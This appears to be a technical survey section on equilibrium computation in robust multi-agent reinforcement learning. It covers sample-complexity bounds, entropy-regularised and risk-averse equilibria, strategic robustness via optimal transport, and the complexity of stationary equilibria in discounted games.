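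*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet et al., 2023) gives an early guarantee for learning from a fixed data set. Its method runs backward induction with the Nash solver whose computational complexity an earlier section discussed. Later papers state the method's data requirement differently. Shi and colleagues translate it into $|\mathcal S|^4 H^4(\prod_i|\mathcal A_i|)^3/\epsilon^2$ draws from a simulator, while *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* gives $H^5|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|^2/\epsilon$.

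Ma and colleagues (2023) gave a method that needs neither the solver nor the joint action table. Each player learns separately from play, and the number of episodes grows with the size of the largest individual action set. The method outputs a correlated equilibrium whose recommendations depend on the history. According to *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, the uncertainty level must be at most the larger of $\epsilon/(|\mathcal S|H^2)$ and $p_{\min}/H$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability.

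With 50 states, 10 steps, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, the limit is 0.001. If the level measures total-variation distance and rewards are at most 1, errors within this limit change a player's total reward by less than 0.05, so an exact equilibrium of the nominal game would already meet the target of 0.1. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also objects that the permitted uncertainty is too small to provide the desired robustness.

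Shi and colleagues handle total-variation sets of any radius. They sample every joint action equally often at every state and step, build an estimated game and solve it backwards. The same number of samples is enough for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but the stage games can be solved in polynomial time only for the last two. Their lower bound depends on the size of the largest action set, $A_*=\max_i|\mathcal A_i|$, while the number of samples they use depends on the product of all the action-set sizes, which left a gap between the two bounds that is exponential in the number of players.

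*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, November 2026) closed the exponential part of that gap for coarse correlated equilibria. Ordinary no-regret learning estimates an action's value from a single observed next state. This estimate is right on average when the value is linear in the transition probabilities, but the worst-case value is not.

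Suppose that two next states are worth 0 and 1, the radius is 1/2, and the opponents have two equally likely actions, each leading to a different state. The worst-case values for the two actions are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. Averaging the transitions first lets nature move all the probability to the state worth 0, so the worst-case value is 0. A learner that looks at one next state at a time cannot tell these two situations apart.

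Wang's algorithm therefore draws a batch of $n$ next states for each joint action that the players actually try. Every player computes its own worst case from the same batch and shifts its policy towards actions that did well. If $u$ is the player's vector of later values, the average error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac{\max_s u(s)-\min_s u(s)}{2\sqrt n},$$

whatever the number of states. The mediator's distribution is the average of the independent policies over all rounds. It can be stored as a list of those policies, and a variant of the algorithm never needs a table of joint actions.

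In the table, $D$ is $H$ or one over the smallest uncertainty level, whichever is less, and the bounds omit logarithms.

| Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Draws from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, sampling every joint action | Nash, correlated, coarse correlated | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ |
| Total variation, sampling what the players try | coarse correlated | $SA_*H^5D^4/\epsilon^4$ |
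| Uniform contamination | coarse correlated | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\epsilon^2$ |
| Total variation around transitions averaged over the opponents | coarse correlated | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\epsilon^4$ |

Here $S$ is the number of states and $A_i$ the number of player $i$'s actions. The third row comes from *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* and the last from *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both papers avoid the product of action counts by changing what the players guard against. In the last row, the uncertainty set depends on the opponents' policies.

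Wang's bound is smaller than that of Shi and colleagues only when $\prod_iA_i/A_*$ exceeds $H^2D^3/\epsilon^2$. With ten steps, a radius of 0.2, ten actions per player and $\epsilon=0.1$, this takes at least eight players. Even then, Wang's bound is about six trillion draws per state, ignoring constant factors. It grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ because the number of rounds and the batch size each grow as $1/\epsilon^2$, and Wang notes that a better rate would need a different estimator or a sharper analysis.

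## General-sum games with strong regularisation or risk aversion

Correlated play makes a general-sum stage game easy to solve because the players share a random signal. In the methods in this section, players randomise independently, but their objectives change. Some methods give each player a large bonus for randomising, and others make each player averse to the risk that its opponent will not play as expected. Either change can give the game a single equilibrium that simple learning rules find, though it may be far from every Nash equilibrium of the original game.

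### When the softmax reply is a contraction

Take a two-player matrix game with payoff tables $A$ and $B$ whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and let each player keep an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$. The best replies are again softmax policies:

$$x_k\propto\exp\big((Ay)_k/\tau\big),\qquad y_\ell\propto\exp\big((x^\top B)_\ell/\tau\big).$$

A zero-sum game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium, a pair that satisfies both formulas, but a general-sum game may have several.

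If player 2 changes its policy by a total-variation distance $d$, player 1's payoff advantage from one row over another changes by at most $2d$. A softmax policy moves by at most $1/(4\tau)$ times the largest change in such an advantage. With two actions, this bound follows from $p(1-p) \le 1/4$, and it also holds with more actions. So player 1's reply moves by at most $d/(2\tau)$, and the same bound holds for player 2's reply when player 1 changes its policy by $d$.

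If $\tau>1/2$, the map from policies to replies is a contraction, meaning that a change in policies causes a smaller change in the replies. The equilibrium is therefore unique, and repeated replies converge to it from any starting point. At $\tau=1$, the distance to the equilibrium at least halves every round. If the payoffs span a range $R$ instead of 1, the threshold is $R/2$, and with $N$ players it is $(N-1)R/2$, regardless of the number of actions.

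No lower threshold works for every two-player game. Let both players receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{2q-1}{\tau},$$

and the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Near the fair coin toss, a small change in $q$ moves $p$ by $1/(2\tau)$ times as much. Below $\tau=1/2$ two more equilibria appear. At $\tau=0.4$ the players match with probabilities near 0.5, or both favour the same action with probability about 0.86.

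### What the large bonus costs

At the threshold, players respond only weakly to payoffs. For example, if one action always pays 1 and 99 others always pay 0, a player with $\tau=1/2$ chooses the good action about 7% of the time.

In battle of the sexes, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, any $\tau$ above 1 is enough. At $\tau=1.25$ each player goes to its favourite event with probability 0.56, so they miss each other 51% of the time. Each could gain 0.14 by always going to its favourite, so this is a fair approximation to the mixed Nash equilibrium. But the two equilibria in which they meet, which both players prefer, no longer exist.

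The problem becomes hard again when $\tau$ is small. As in zero-sum games, the bonus changes a player's payoff by at most $\tau\log n$, where $n$ is the player's number of actions, so at an equilibrium of the regularised game no player can gain more than that by deviating in the original game. With $\tau=1/(n\log n)$ the error is at most $1/n$, the accuracy at which Chen, Deng and Teng proved two-player games PPAD-hard. Therefore, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\tau$ for all games. With $\tau=\epsilon/\log n$ for a small constant $\epsilon$, Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial lower bound applies, assuming PPAD-ETH. Neither argument covers values of $\tau$ between roughly $1/\log n$ and $1/2$.

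In the easy range, the bound $\tau\log n$ is uninformative once each player has eight or more actions, because it then exceeds the whole range of payoffs. One can still measure how far the result is from a Nash equilibrium by computing how much each player would gain by deviating, which requires only a best response for each.

### Several stages

In a game with several steps, the later bonuses grow with $\tau$, so one might expect the threshold to run away as the weight rises. Whether it does depends on the numbers of actions. If a player's actions have expected payoffs $u_1,\dots,u_n$, its best regularised payoff is

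$$\tau\log\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}=\tau\log n+\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_k e^{u_k/\tau}\Big).$$

The last term lies between the average and the maximum of the $u_k$. Only the term $\tau\log n$ grows with $\tau$. If the player has the same number of actions in every state, this term is the same everywhere and doesn't affect earlier choices. If rewards also lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs in the first stage game span at most $H$, and $\tau>H/2$ is enough for backward induction with softmax replies. The weight $\tau$ can also fall over time, since the last step needs only $\tau>1/2$.

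If the numbers of actions range from $n_{\min}$ to $n_{\max}$, the first stage game may span as much as

$$H+(H-1)\,\tau\log\frac{n_{\max}}{n_{\min}} .$$

A contraction requires $2\tau$ to exceed this quantity, which is impossible for any $\tau$ once $(H-1)\log(n_{\max}/n_{\min})$ reaches 2. This explains why the earlier four-step game without rewards had three equilibria at every $\tau$, since that expression equals $3\log2\approx2.08$ there. With three steps it equals $2\log2\approx1.39$, and the fair coin toss is the only equilibrium.

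A Kullback–Leibler penalty relative to the uniform policy removes the $\tau\log n$ term, so $\tau>H/2$ is enough for any numbers of actions. The PPAD-hard games built earlier with that penalty do not contradict this, because their fines are much larger than $\tau$.

### Risk aversion towards the opponent

The threshold above depends on the size of the payoffs. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, remove this dependence by combining the bonus with risk aversion. They use convex risk measures, which assign each random payoff a number for its risk. Raising the payoff in any outcome never increases its risk, adding a constant $m$ to every outcome lowers the risk by $m$, and the risk of a weighted average of two payoffs is at most the same weighted average of their risks.

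By a theorem of Föllmer and Schied, every such measure on finitely many outcomes is a worst case with a price attached. An adversary may replace the true distribution with another one, but it pays a penalty for doing so. In a game, the random outcome is the opponent's action. Player 1's payoff becomes

$$\min_p\Big[x^\top Ap+\frac1{\kappa_1}D(p,y)\Big]-\tau_1\nu(x),$$

where $p$ is the adversary's replacement for $y$, $D$ is the penalty, $\kappa_1$ measures risk aversion and $\nu$ is a convex regulariser. When $D$ is the KL divergence, the minimum has the closed form

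$$-\frac1{\kappa_1}\log\sum_\ell y_\ell\exp\big(-\kappa_1(x^\top A)_\ell\big).$$

A payoff of 0 or 1 that depends on the opponent's fair coin is worth 0.5 to a risk-neutral player, 0.38 at $\kappa=1$ and 0.07 at $\kappa=10$. The player is averse only to randomness outside its control, because an equilibrium might not exist if it also disliked its own randomising. The aggregate version above averages over the player's own actions before measuring risk. A second version measures the risk of each action separately and then averages, which is less conservative but needs stricter conditions.

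Risk aversion alone does not make every game easy to solve, because the game approaches the original one as $\kappa$ tends to 0. The published version, *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025), adds that no class of plain quantal response equilibria is known to be computable in all games, because the regularisation weight required depends on the game.

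### Why the payoffs cancel

The proof makes each adversary a player. Player 1 chooses $x$, and its adversary chooses $p$. Their payoffs are

$$x^\top Ap+\tfrac1{\kappa_1}D(p,y)-\tau_1\nu(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -x^\top Ap-\tfrac1{\kappa_1}D(p,y)+\tfrac1{\kappa_1}\nu(y).$$

The last term doesn't affect the adversary's choices, because the adversary doesn't control $y$. It is included to simplify the sum of the two payoffs, in which the table $A$ and the penalty cancel, leaving $-\tau_1\nu(x)+\nu(y)/\kappa_1$. The payoffs of player 2 and its adversary likewise sum to $-\tau_2\nu(y)+\nu(x)/\kappa_2$. Each payoff table appears only in the payoffs of one player and its own adversary, so it doesn't matter whether $A$ and $B$ are opposed, identical or unrelated.

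Now give the second pair a weight $w>0$ and add everything up:

$$-\Big(\tau_1-\frac{w}{\kappa_2}\Big)\nu(x)-\Big(w\tau_2-\frac1{\kappa_1}\Big)\nu(y).$$

This total is concave if $w$ lies between $1/(\kappa_1\tau_2)$ and $\kappa_2\tau_1$. Such a $w$ exists exactly when

$$(\tau_1\kappa_1)(\tau_2\kappa_2)\ge1 .$$

The rest of the proof follows the argument for zero-sum polymatrix games, starting from the coarse correlated equilibrium that the four players approach by no-regret learning. A player's payoff from a fixed deviation is convex in the others' choices, so replacing those choices with their averages cannot raise that payoff. The total payoff is concave, so averaging everyone's choices cannot lower the total. It follows that no player can gain by deviating from the averages, and the averages of $x$ and $y$ form a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

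The regulariser has to be compatible with the penalty. A KL penalty $D(p,y)$ works with the log barrier, $\nu(x)=-\sum_k\log x_k$, and the reverse divergence, $\sum_\ell y_\ell\log(y_\ell/p_\ell)$, works with negative entropy. Both pairs lead to the condition above.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, obtain a condition of the same kind from the gradients of the four payoffs. A game is monotone if, for any two sets of policies, the change in the players' loss gradients never points against the change in policies. The payoff tables cancel in this test too. For the KL penalty and the log barrier, with equal parameters for both players, what remains is one small matrix for each action of the opponent:

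$$\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac1{\kappa p_\ell}&-\dfrac1{2\kappa y_\ell}\\[2mm]-\dfrac1{2\kappa y_\ell}&\dfrac{\tau}{y_\ell^2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is positive if $\tau\kappa>p_\ell/4$, so $\tau\kappa>1/4$ always suffices. The 2024 theorem asks for $\tau\kappa\ge1$, which is four times as much.

With more than two players, the theorem requires each $\tau_i$ to be at least the sum of $1/\kappa_j$ over the other players. It also assumes that the penalty is jointly convex in the adversary's distribution and the opponents' policies. The KL divergence from a product of two policies fails this assumption. If two opponents both always play the first action, or both always play the second, and the adversary copies them, the divergence is 0 in either case. Averaging the two cases gives an adversary whose actions are perfectly correlated and opponents who each choose between the two actions independently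 with equal probability. The divergence is then $\log 2$, whereas convexity would require 0. The assumption holds if payoffs come from pairs of players and each player has a separate adversary for each opponent.

### What the condition excludes

The product $\tau\kappa$ has no units. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling $\kappa$ and halving $\tau$, which leaves the condition unaffected but changes the equilibrium. With $\tau\kappa=1$, small payoffs lead to nearly uniform play and large ones to nearly worst-case play. A player with weak regularisation (small $\tau$) must be strongly risk-averse (large $\kappa$) to meet the condition, unless the opponent's parameters compensate.

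In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters get 4 each if both choose stag. A hunter who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who chooses stag alone gets 0. With $\tau=\kappa=1$ and the log barrier, the only equilibrium has each hunter choosing stag with probability 0.33. Each then expects a payoff of about 1.78, less than the 2 guaranteed by choosing hare. With $\kappa=10$ and $\tau=0.1$, the probability of choosing stag falls to about 0.05. As $\kappa$ shrinks and $\tau$ grows, it rises towards 1/2 but never above it, so this family of equilibria does not include the one in which both hunt stag.

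### Finite-horizon games

In the Markov version, players also fear the environment. Mazumdar and colleagues compute each entry of a stage game as

$$Q_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\min_{\tilde P}\Big[\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s')V_i(s')+D_{\text{env}}\big(\tilde P,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

This is a softer form of $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty, in which nature is penalised for choosing distant models instead of being confined to a fixed set. A fixed set is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The two players' tables then no longer sum to zero, which is what made robust zero-sum games PPAD-hard. That causes no difficulty here, because the condition on $\tau$ and $\kappa$ does not depend on the tables. Backward induction solves each stage in turn, and the growth of later bonuses doesn't matter either. The condition covers both the definition of the equilibrium,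 which counts the regulariser only at the current step, and the printed algorithm, which also passes it back to earlier steps.

Robustness to the model is therefore available in polynomial time for every finite-horizon game with two players, provided both accept this form of caution about each other. If the transitions are unknown, the proof needs about

$$\frac{L^2H^2|\mathcal S|^2\prod_i|\mathcal A_i|}{\epsilon^2}$$

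draws from a simulator, up to logarithms, where $L$ bounds how fast the environment penalty changes with the nominal probabilities. The theorem as printed leaves out the factor $1/\epsilon^2$.

### The experiments

Mazumdar and colleagues test their equilibria on 13 matching-pennies games that other researchers had run with human subjects. In one game, player 1 chooses between a safe row, which pays 200 in the first column and 160 in the second, and a risky row, which pays 370 or 10. Player 2 gets 160 or 10 against the safe row and 200 or 370 against the risky one. The Nash equilibrium puts probability 0.53 on the safe row and 0.47 on the first column. For each of the 13 games, some parameters in the tractable region reproduce the subjects' average play to within 1%.

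This shows that the tractable region is broad enough to describe how people play, but it is weak evidence that they play this way, because the model has four free parameters to match the two observed frequencies in each game. The computed policies varied by about 2% over 20 runs of gradient descent with $10^4$ steps each.

The second test is a 6×6 grid with a cliff. An agent loses 2 for falling off and earns 1 for reaching its goal. It moves as intended with probability 0.9, or 0.5 when the other agent is within one cell, and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. With more risk-averse settings, agent 1 takes a longer route away from the cliff, and agent 2 never reaches its goal because it keeps out of agent 1's way. With less risk-averse settings, both reach their goals by a riskier path, and agent 1 waits in a corner until agent 2 has passed. These are two illustrative runs without success rates.

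### Large state spaces and games without a last step

Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the approach to state spaces too large for a table. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a vector of $d$ known features. Their algorithm estimates values by regression, adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions and solves a risk-averse stage game at every state it meets. Regret here is the largest gain any player could have made by deviating, added up over $K$ episodes. It is at most of order

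$$L\,B\sqrt{Kd^3H^3}+KH\big(\epsilon_{\text{env}}+L(\epsilon_{\text{pol}}+\epsilon_{\text{eq}})\big),\qquad B=H(1+\tau\log|\mathcal A|),$$

up to logarithms. $L$ measures how strongly the environment's risk measure reacts to errors, and the three $\epsilon$ terms are errors in estimating the two kinds of risk and in solving the stage games. The size of the state space doesn't appear. The second part grows in proportion to $K$, so the average gain per episode settles at a level set by those errors.

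Gonzales and colleagues also state that the equilibrium is unique and a Lipschitz function of the payoffs, so a small error in the payoffs changes the policies at most proportionally. Nash equilibria lack this property. In a coordination game that pays 1 for matching on the first action and $\alpha$ for matching on the second, common selection rules jump from one equilibrium to the other as $\alpha$ passes 1. However, their corollary derives the Lipschitz constant from the curvature of each player's own payoff, which guarantees a unique best reply but not a unique equilibrium. The same coordination game at $\alpha=1$, with an entropy weight of 0.1 and almost no risk aversion, meets the corollary's conditions but has three equilibria.

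Zhang and Mazumdar prove the Lipschitz property under the stronger assumption that the four-player game is strongly monotone with some constant $m$. The policies then change by at most $2(\sqrt{|\mathcal A_1|}+\sqrt{|\mathcal A_2|})/m$ times the largest payoff error. Gonzales and colleagues analyse in most detail the special case that pairs a KL penalty with entropy, and no payoff-free condition like the 2024 one exists for this pair. Their regret bound still holds if a solver with error $\epsilon_{\text{eq}}$ is available.

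In their experiments, the agents first played a stag hunt on a 9×9 grid, with the payoffs above. The least risk-averse teams learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 per episode, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When a partner sometimes made a fixed move instead of following its policy, the hare teams kept nearly all their return, while the stag teams lost much of theirs. A stag team would have to lose two thirds of its return before it did worse than a hare team.

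The case for risk aversion is stronger in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. With a partner who made a fixed move 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while agents trained with a Nash solver, with entropy regularisation alone or with little risk aversion kept less than 40%. When paired with Nash-trained partners they had not trained with, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as those partners. This compares the returns of the two partners, so it does not show that the pair did better overall.

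For discounted games, Zhang and Mazumdar add the regulariser at every step and use the equilibrium values of each stage game as the next estimate of the later values. This update is a contraction if the discount factor is below a limit that depends on how strongly monotone the stage games are. The limit arises because a change in later values also changes the opponent's policy, which adds to the change in a player's own value. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) develops a method for learning the same equilibria in infinite-horizon games, with agents updating their policies and value estimates together.

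### Opponents who may deviate by a limited amount

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player maximises its worst expected payoff over all policies within transport distance $r$ of the opponent's actual policy. The transport distance between two policies is the least cost of turning one into the other by moving probability between actions, given a cost for each pair. If every move has cost 1, it equals the total-variation distance. With $r=0$ the equilibria are Nash equilibria. With a large enough $r$, each player plays its security strategy, the policy with the best guarantee against any opponent. A quantal response equilibrium, by contrast, moves from Nash towards uniform play as regularisation gets stronger.

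In one example, a car approaches a family at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses after all, the car loses 50 and the family loses 100. From $r=0.03$, the car slows down instead in that equilibrium. For $r$ between 0.11 and 0.65, the only equilibrium has the car slow down and the family wait. From $r=0.66$, the car stops and the family still waits.

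Caution can also raise both players' expected payoffs. In an inspection game, a worker gets 5 for working, 10 for shirking unnoticed and 0 for being caught. The employer gets −5 for catching a shirker, −10 for missing one, 0 for inspecting a worker who is working and 5 for not inspecting one who is. In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time, giving the worker an expected payoff of 5 and the employer −2.5. With $r=0.25$, both probabilities fall to a quarter, and the expected payoffs rise to 5.625 for the worker and 0.625 for the employer.

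In zero-sum games, guarding against the opponent is computationally easier than guarding against errors in the model. One linear programme finds a strategically robust equilibrium for every $r$, whereas interval uncertainty about the payments makes the problem PPAD-hard. Let $(x^\star,y^\star)$ be an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with value $v$. Player 1's policy $x^\star$ guarantees $v$ against every opponent, including those near $y^\star$. Any other policy gets at most $v$ against $y^\star$, so its worst case over the policies near $y^\star$ is also at most $v$. Therefore $x^\star$ is still a best reply, and the same holds for player 2. The argument also works for the risk-averse payoffs above when there is no regulariser, because the penalty is zero at the opponent's true policy. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that these payoffs no longer sum to zero, but the equilibria of the original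 game remain equilibria.

In general-sum games, Lanzetti and colleagues prove that computing an approximate strategically robust equilibrium is in PPAD. By duality, a player's best reply solves a linear programme in which a fictitious opponent may switch actions for a penalty. The problem then becomes a concave game. For two players, it is also a linear complementarity problem, the kind that the Lemke–Howson method solves. Since security strategies can be computed by linear programming alone, they conjecture that robustness may make equilibria easier to compute.

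The conjecture cannot hold at every radius. With total-variation distance and payoffs between 0 and 1, the worst case lowers a player's payoff by at most $r$, so every strategically robust equilibrium is an $r$-approximate Nash equilibrium. Computing one is therefore PPAD-hard at $r=1/n$. Larger radii remain open, but Ganzfried's safe equilibria, a related concept that Lanzetti and colleagues discuss, give reason to doubt the conjecture there too. In a safe equilibrium, each player expects its opponent to be rational with probability $1-r$ and as harmful as possible otherwise.

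Any game with payoffs between 0 and 1 can be extended by giving each player an extra action. If only one player uses it, both get −1, and if both use it, both get −2. Neither player uses the extra action, because every ordinary action gives a higher payoff. But the opponent's extra action is always the worst case, and it gives a player −1 whichever ordinary action that player chooses. The players therefore face the original game with its payoffs multiplied by $1-r$ and shifted by a constant. Safe equilibria are thus PPAD-hard to compute for every fixed $r<1$, and easy to compute only at $r=1$.

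The dynamic version is more encouraging, though it concerns a different kind of game. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar, 2026) studies players, such as vehicles in a platoon, who steer a linear system with continuous inputs. Each player imagines an adversary that controls the others' inputs and incurs a quadratic penalty for departing from those players' policies. A very high penalty recovers Nash equilibrium. As the penalty vanishes, and provided a separate penalty keeps the adversary's inputs bounded, each player solves the classical worst-case design problem called $\mathcal H_\infty$ control.

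With quadratic costs and an infinite horizon, sufficiently robust players provably have a stationary equilibrium with linear policies. This equilibrium is unique within a region that grows with the players' robustness, and repeated best responses converge to it at a geometric rate. Other players' policies enter each player's problem only through the penalty, so a weaker penalty makes each player's problem depend less on those policies. There is no corresponding theorem for strategically robust equilibria with a hard limit in finite Markov games.

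## Discounted and long-run average games

A discounted game has no last stage, so backward induction cannot start from one. But the players face the same future each time they return to a state, so they can use stationary policies, in which the action probabilities depend only on the state. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, and Kardeş and colleagues extended this to robust games. Finding one is a fixed-point problem, because the values $V$ that the players expect from the next step onward must equal the values they get by playing an equilibrium of the resulting stage games.

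### When the robust update contracts

In a zero-sum game with an $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty set, player 1's values are updated by

$$(TV)(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[\min_{(r,P)\in\,\mathcal U_{s,a}}\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\Big)\Big]_a ,$$

where val is the value of the zero-sum matrix game with one entry for each joint action $a$. This single table serves both players if, at every update, the two players' tables sum to one number that is the same for every state and joint action. Equal reward intervals and uniform contamination both meet this condition, although under contamination the number depends on the current values.

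Suppose two estimates of $V$ differ by at most $d$ at every state. Any average of the later values then differs by at most $d$, and so does the worst average. Each entry of the table therefore differs by at most $\gamma d$, and the value of a matrix game never changes by more than its largest entry change. So one update shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$. If the worst-case rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the updates start from $V=0$, the error after $t$ rounds is at most $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$. Policies computed from values with error $\delta$ leave each player a possible gain of at most $4\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium takes at most

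$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{4}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon}$$

rounds, each with one linear programme per state. For $\epsilon=0.1$ that is 83 rounds at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1,290 at $\gamma=0.99$. Contamination makes the task easier, because it lowers the effective discount factor to $\gamma(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.1$, the 1,290 rounds fall to about 100.

The update is a contraction against a shared adversary, with no condition on the sums, because player 1's table is the only one. If the players have separate worst cases and the sums are unequal, each stage game is general-sum and may have several equilibria. A small change in $V$ can then move play from one equilibrium to another, so the contraction argument fails.

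### Discount factors close to 1

The number of rounds grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a discount factor such as $1-2^{-50}$, which takes only 50 binary digits to write down, would require more than $10^{15}$ rounds of plain iteration. Algorithms whose running time does not depend on $\gamma$ have long existed for zero-sum games with one mover per state and a known model, but for decades nobody could prove that any of them ran in polynomial time. The standard form of the problem is Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, a 1992 model in which players and chance move a token around a graph.

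Two groups found quasi-polynomial algorithms in October 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists OpenAI's algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) covers any map that contracts in the largest coordinate difference, including the robust update above. The algorithm keeps a box around the fixed point. In each round, for every coordinate, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the width. It chooses a face it can move without excluding the fixed point by solving problems with half as many coordinates and taking a majority vote over many weak answers. With $d$ states the running time is about $\big(\log\frac1{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^{O(\log^2 d)}$, and the algorithm solves simple stochastic games exactly.

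In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, gave an exact polynomial-time algorithm for games with one mover per state and no chance moves, at any discount factor. The algorithm keeps one policy for each player. The payoffs these policies guarantee give a lower and an upper bound on the value of each state, and every update at least halves the largest gap between the bounds. The possible non-zero gaps fall into polynomially many size ranges, so the largest gap must reach zero after polynomially many updates.

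The algorithm then removes chance states one at a time. It replaces each with an end state of unknown value $x$, solves the smaller game, and uses the results to compute the value the original chance state would have. This computed value minus $x$ falls steadily as $x$ rises and is zero only when $x$ is the true value. Each removal roughly squares the running time, so a game of size $N$ with $k$ chance states takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, which is polynomial only when $k$ is fixed.

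One lemma in the same paper appears to settle the general case. For any map of a $d$-dimensional cube into itself that never increases the largest coordinate difference between two points, it finds a point that the map moves by at most $2^{-q}$, in time polynomial in $d$ and $q$. A month earlier, Soleymani and Farina had pointed out that such a method would solve simple stochastic games in polynomial time, and therefore also discounted and mean-payoff games with one mover per state. Lu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and nobody else seems to have published it by early December 2026. The conclusion depends on their lemma, which adapts a construction from an OpenAI preprint on linear programming.

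The lemma also applies to robust games. When the robust update is a contraction, the lemma would give a way to compute the values to any polynomial number of digits in polynomial time, even when $\gamma$ is exponentially close to 1.

### One mover per state is no longer easy

With a last stage, games with one mover per state are easy even if the players' interests are unrelated. Without one, they are hard. Take two states with $\gamma=3/4$. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2, and player 2 pays player 1 an uncertain amount:

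| State | Action | Payment | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | −2 to 3 | 1 |
| 1 | Send | −3 to 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Keep | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Send | −3 to 3 | 1 |

After adding 3 to every worst case, player 1 plans with rewards of 1, 0, 3 and 0, and player 2 with 0, 3, 1 and 0. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send, because it then gets 3 at every step in state 2. If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send play back to get its own 3 again. If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep too. In the only stationary robust equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman first found a general-sum game of this kind. By contrast, Shapley showed that in a zero-sum game with one mover per state and known rewards, both players have optimal stationary policies that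 never randomise.

Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, proved that finding a stationary equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game with one mover per state is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang had already shown hardness at some small constant error that they did not specify, and Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford had done so for games with many players. Both proofs encode circuits whose gates compute with approximate numbers. Hansen and Nie start from Pure-Circuit, a simpler puzzle in which each node is 0, 1 or undecided. The puzzle stays hard when its nodes fall into two groups that interact only with each other, so one player can control each group. With rewards between 0 and 1 and payoffs multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on the same scale, the problem is hard for every error below

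$$\frac{3-2\sqrt2}{288}\approx0.0006 .$$

The interval construction from the one-stage case applies here at each state and action. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers a player's payoff by the same amount everywhere, and intervals in a zero-sum game can then reproduce any two reward tables. Finding a stationary robust equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard at the same errors, even in a zero-sum game where only one player moves at each state. Summing payoffs from state to state satisfies the additive condition that was enough for backward induction, but that condition no longer helps because there is no last stage to start from.

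A two-player game of this kind with rational data always has a rational stationary equilibrium, which Lemke's algorithm, a relative of the Lemke–Howson method, can in principle find. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. With four players, finding an exact stationary equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm when they wrote.

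Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is also PPAD-hard. In games where only one player moves in each state, a mediator has nothing to coordinate, so every such equilibrium is a stationary Nash equilibrium. But in games with a last stage, solving one linear programme per state and step is enough to find a coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Cutting the game off

The hardness comes from insisting on stationary policies. Players who can count steps may stop planning after step $H$ and do anything afterwards. With normalised payoffs, everything after that step is worth at most $\gamma^H$, so an equilibrium of the first $H$ steps is a $\gamma^H$-approximate equilibrium of the whole game. The required horizon is

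$$H=\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\log(1/\gamma)} .$$

At $\gamma=1/2$, eleven steps bring the error below 0.0005, which is under Hansen and Nie's threshold. The bound also holds for robust payoffs because the later rewards stay between 0 and 1 in every model.

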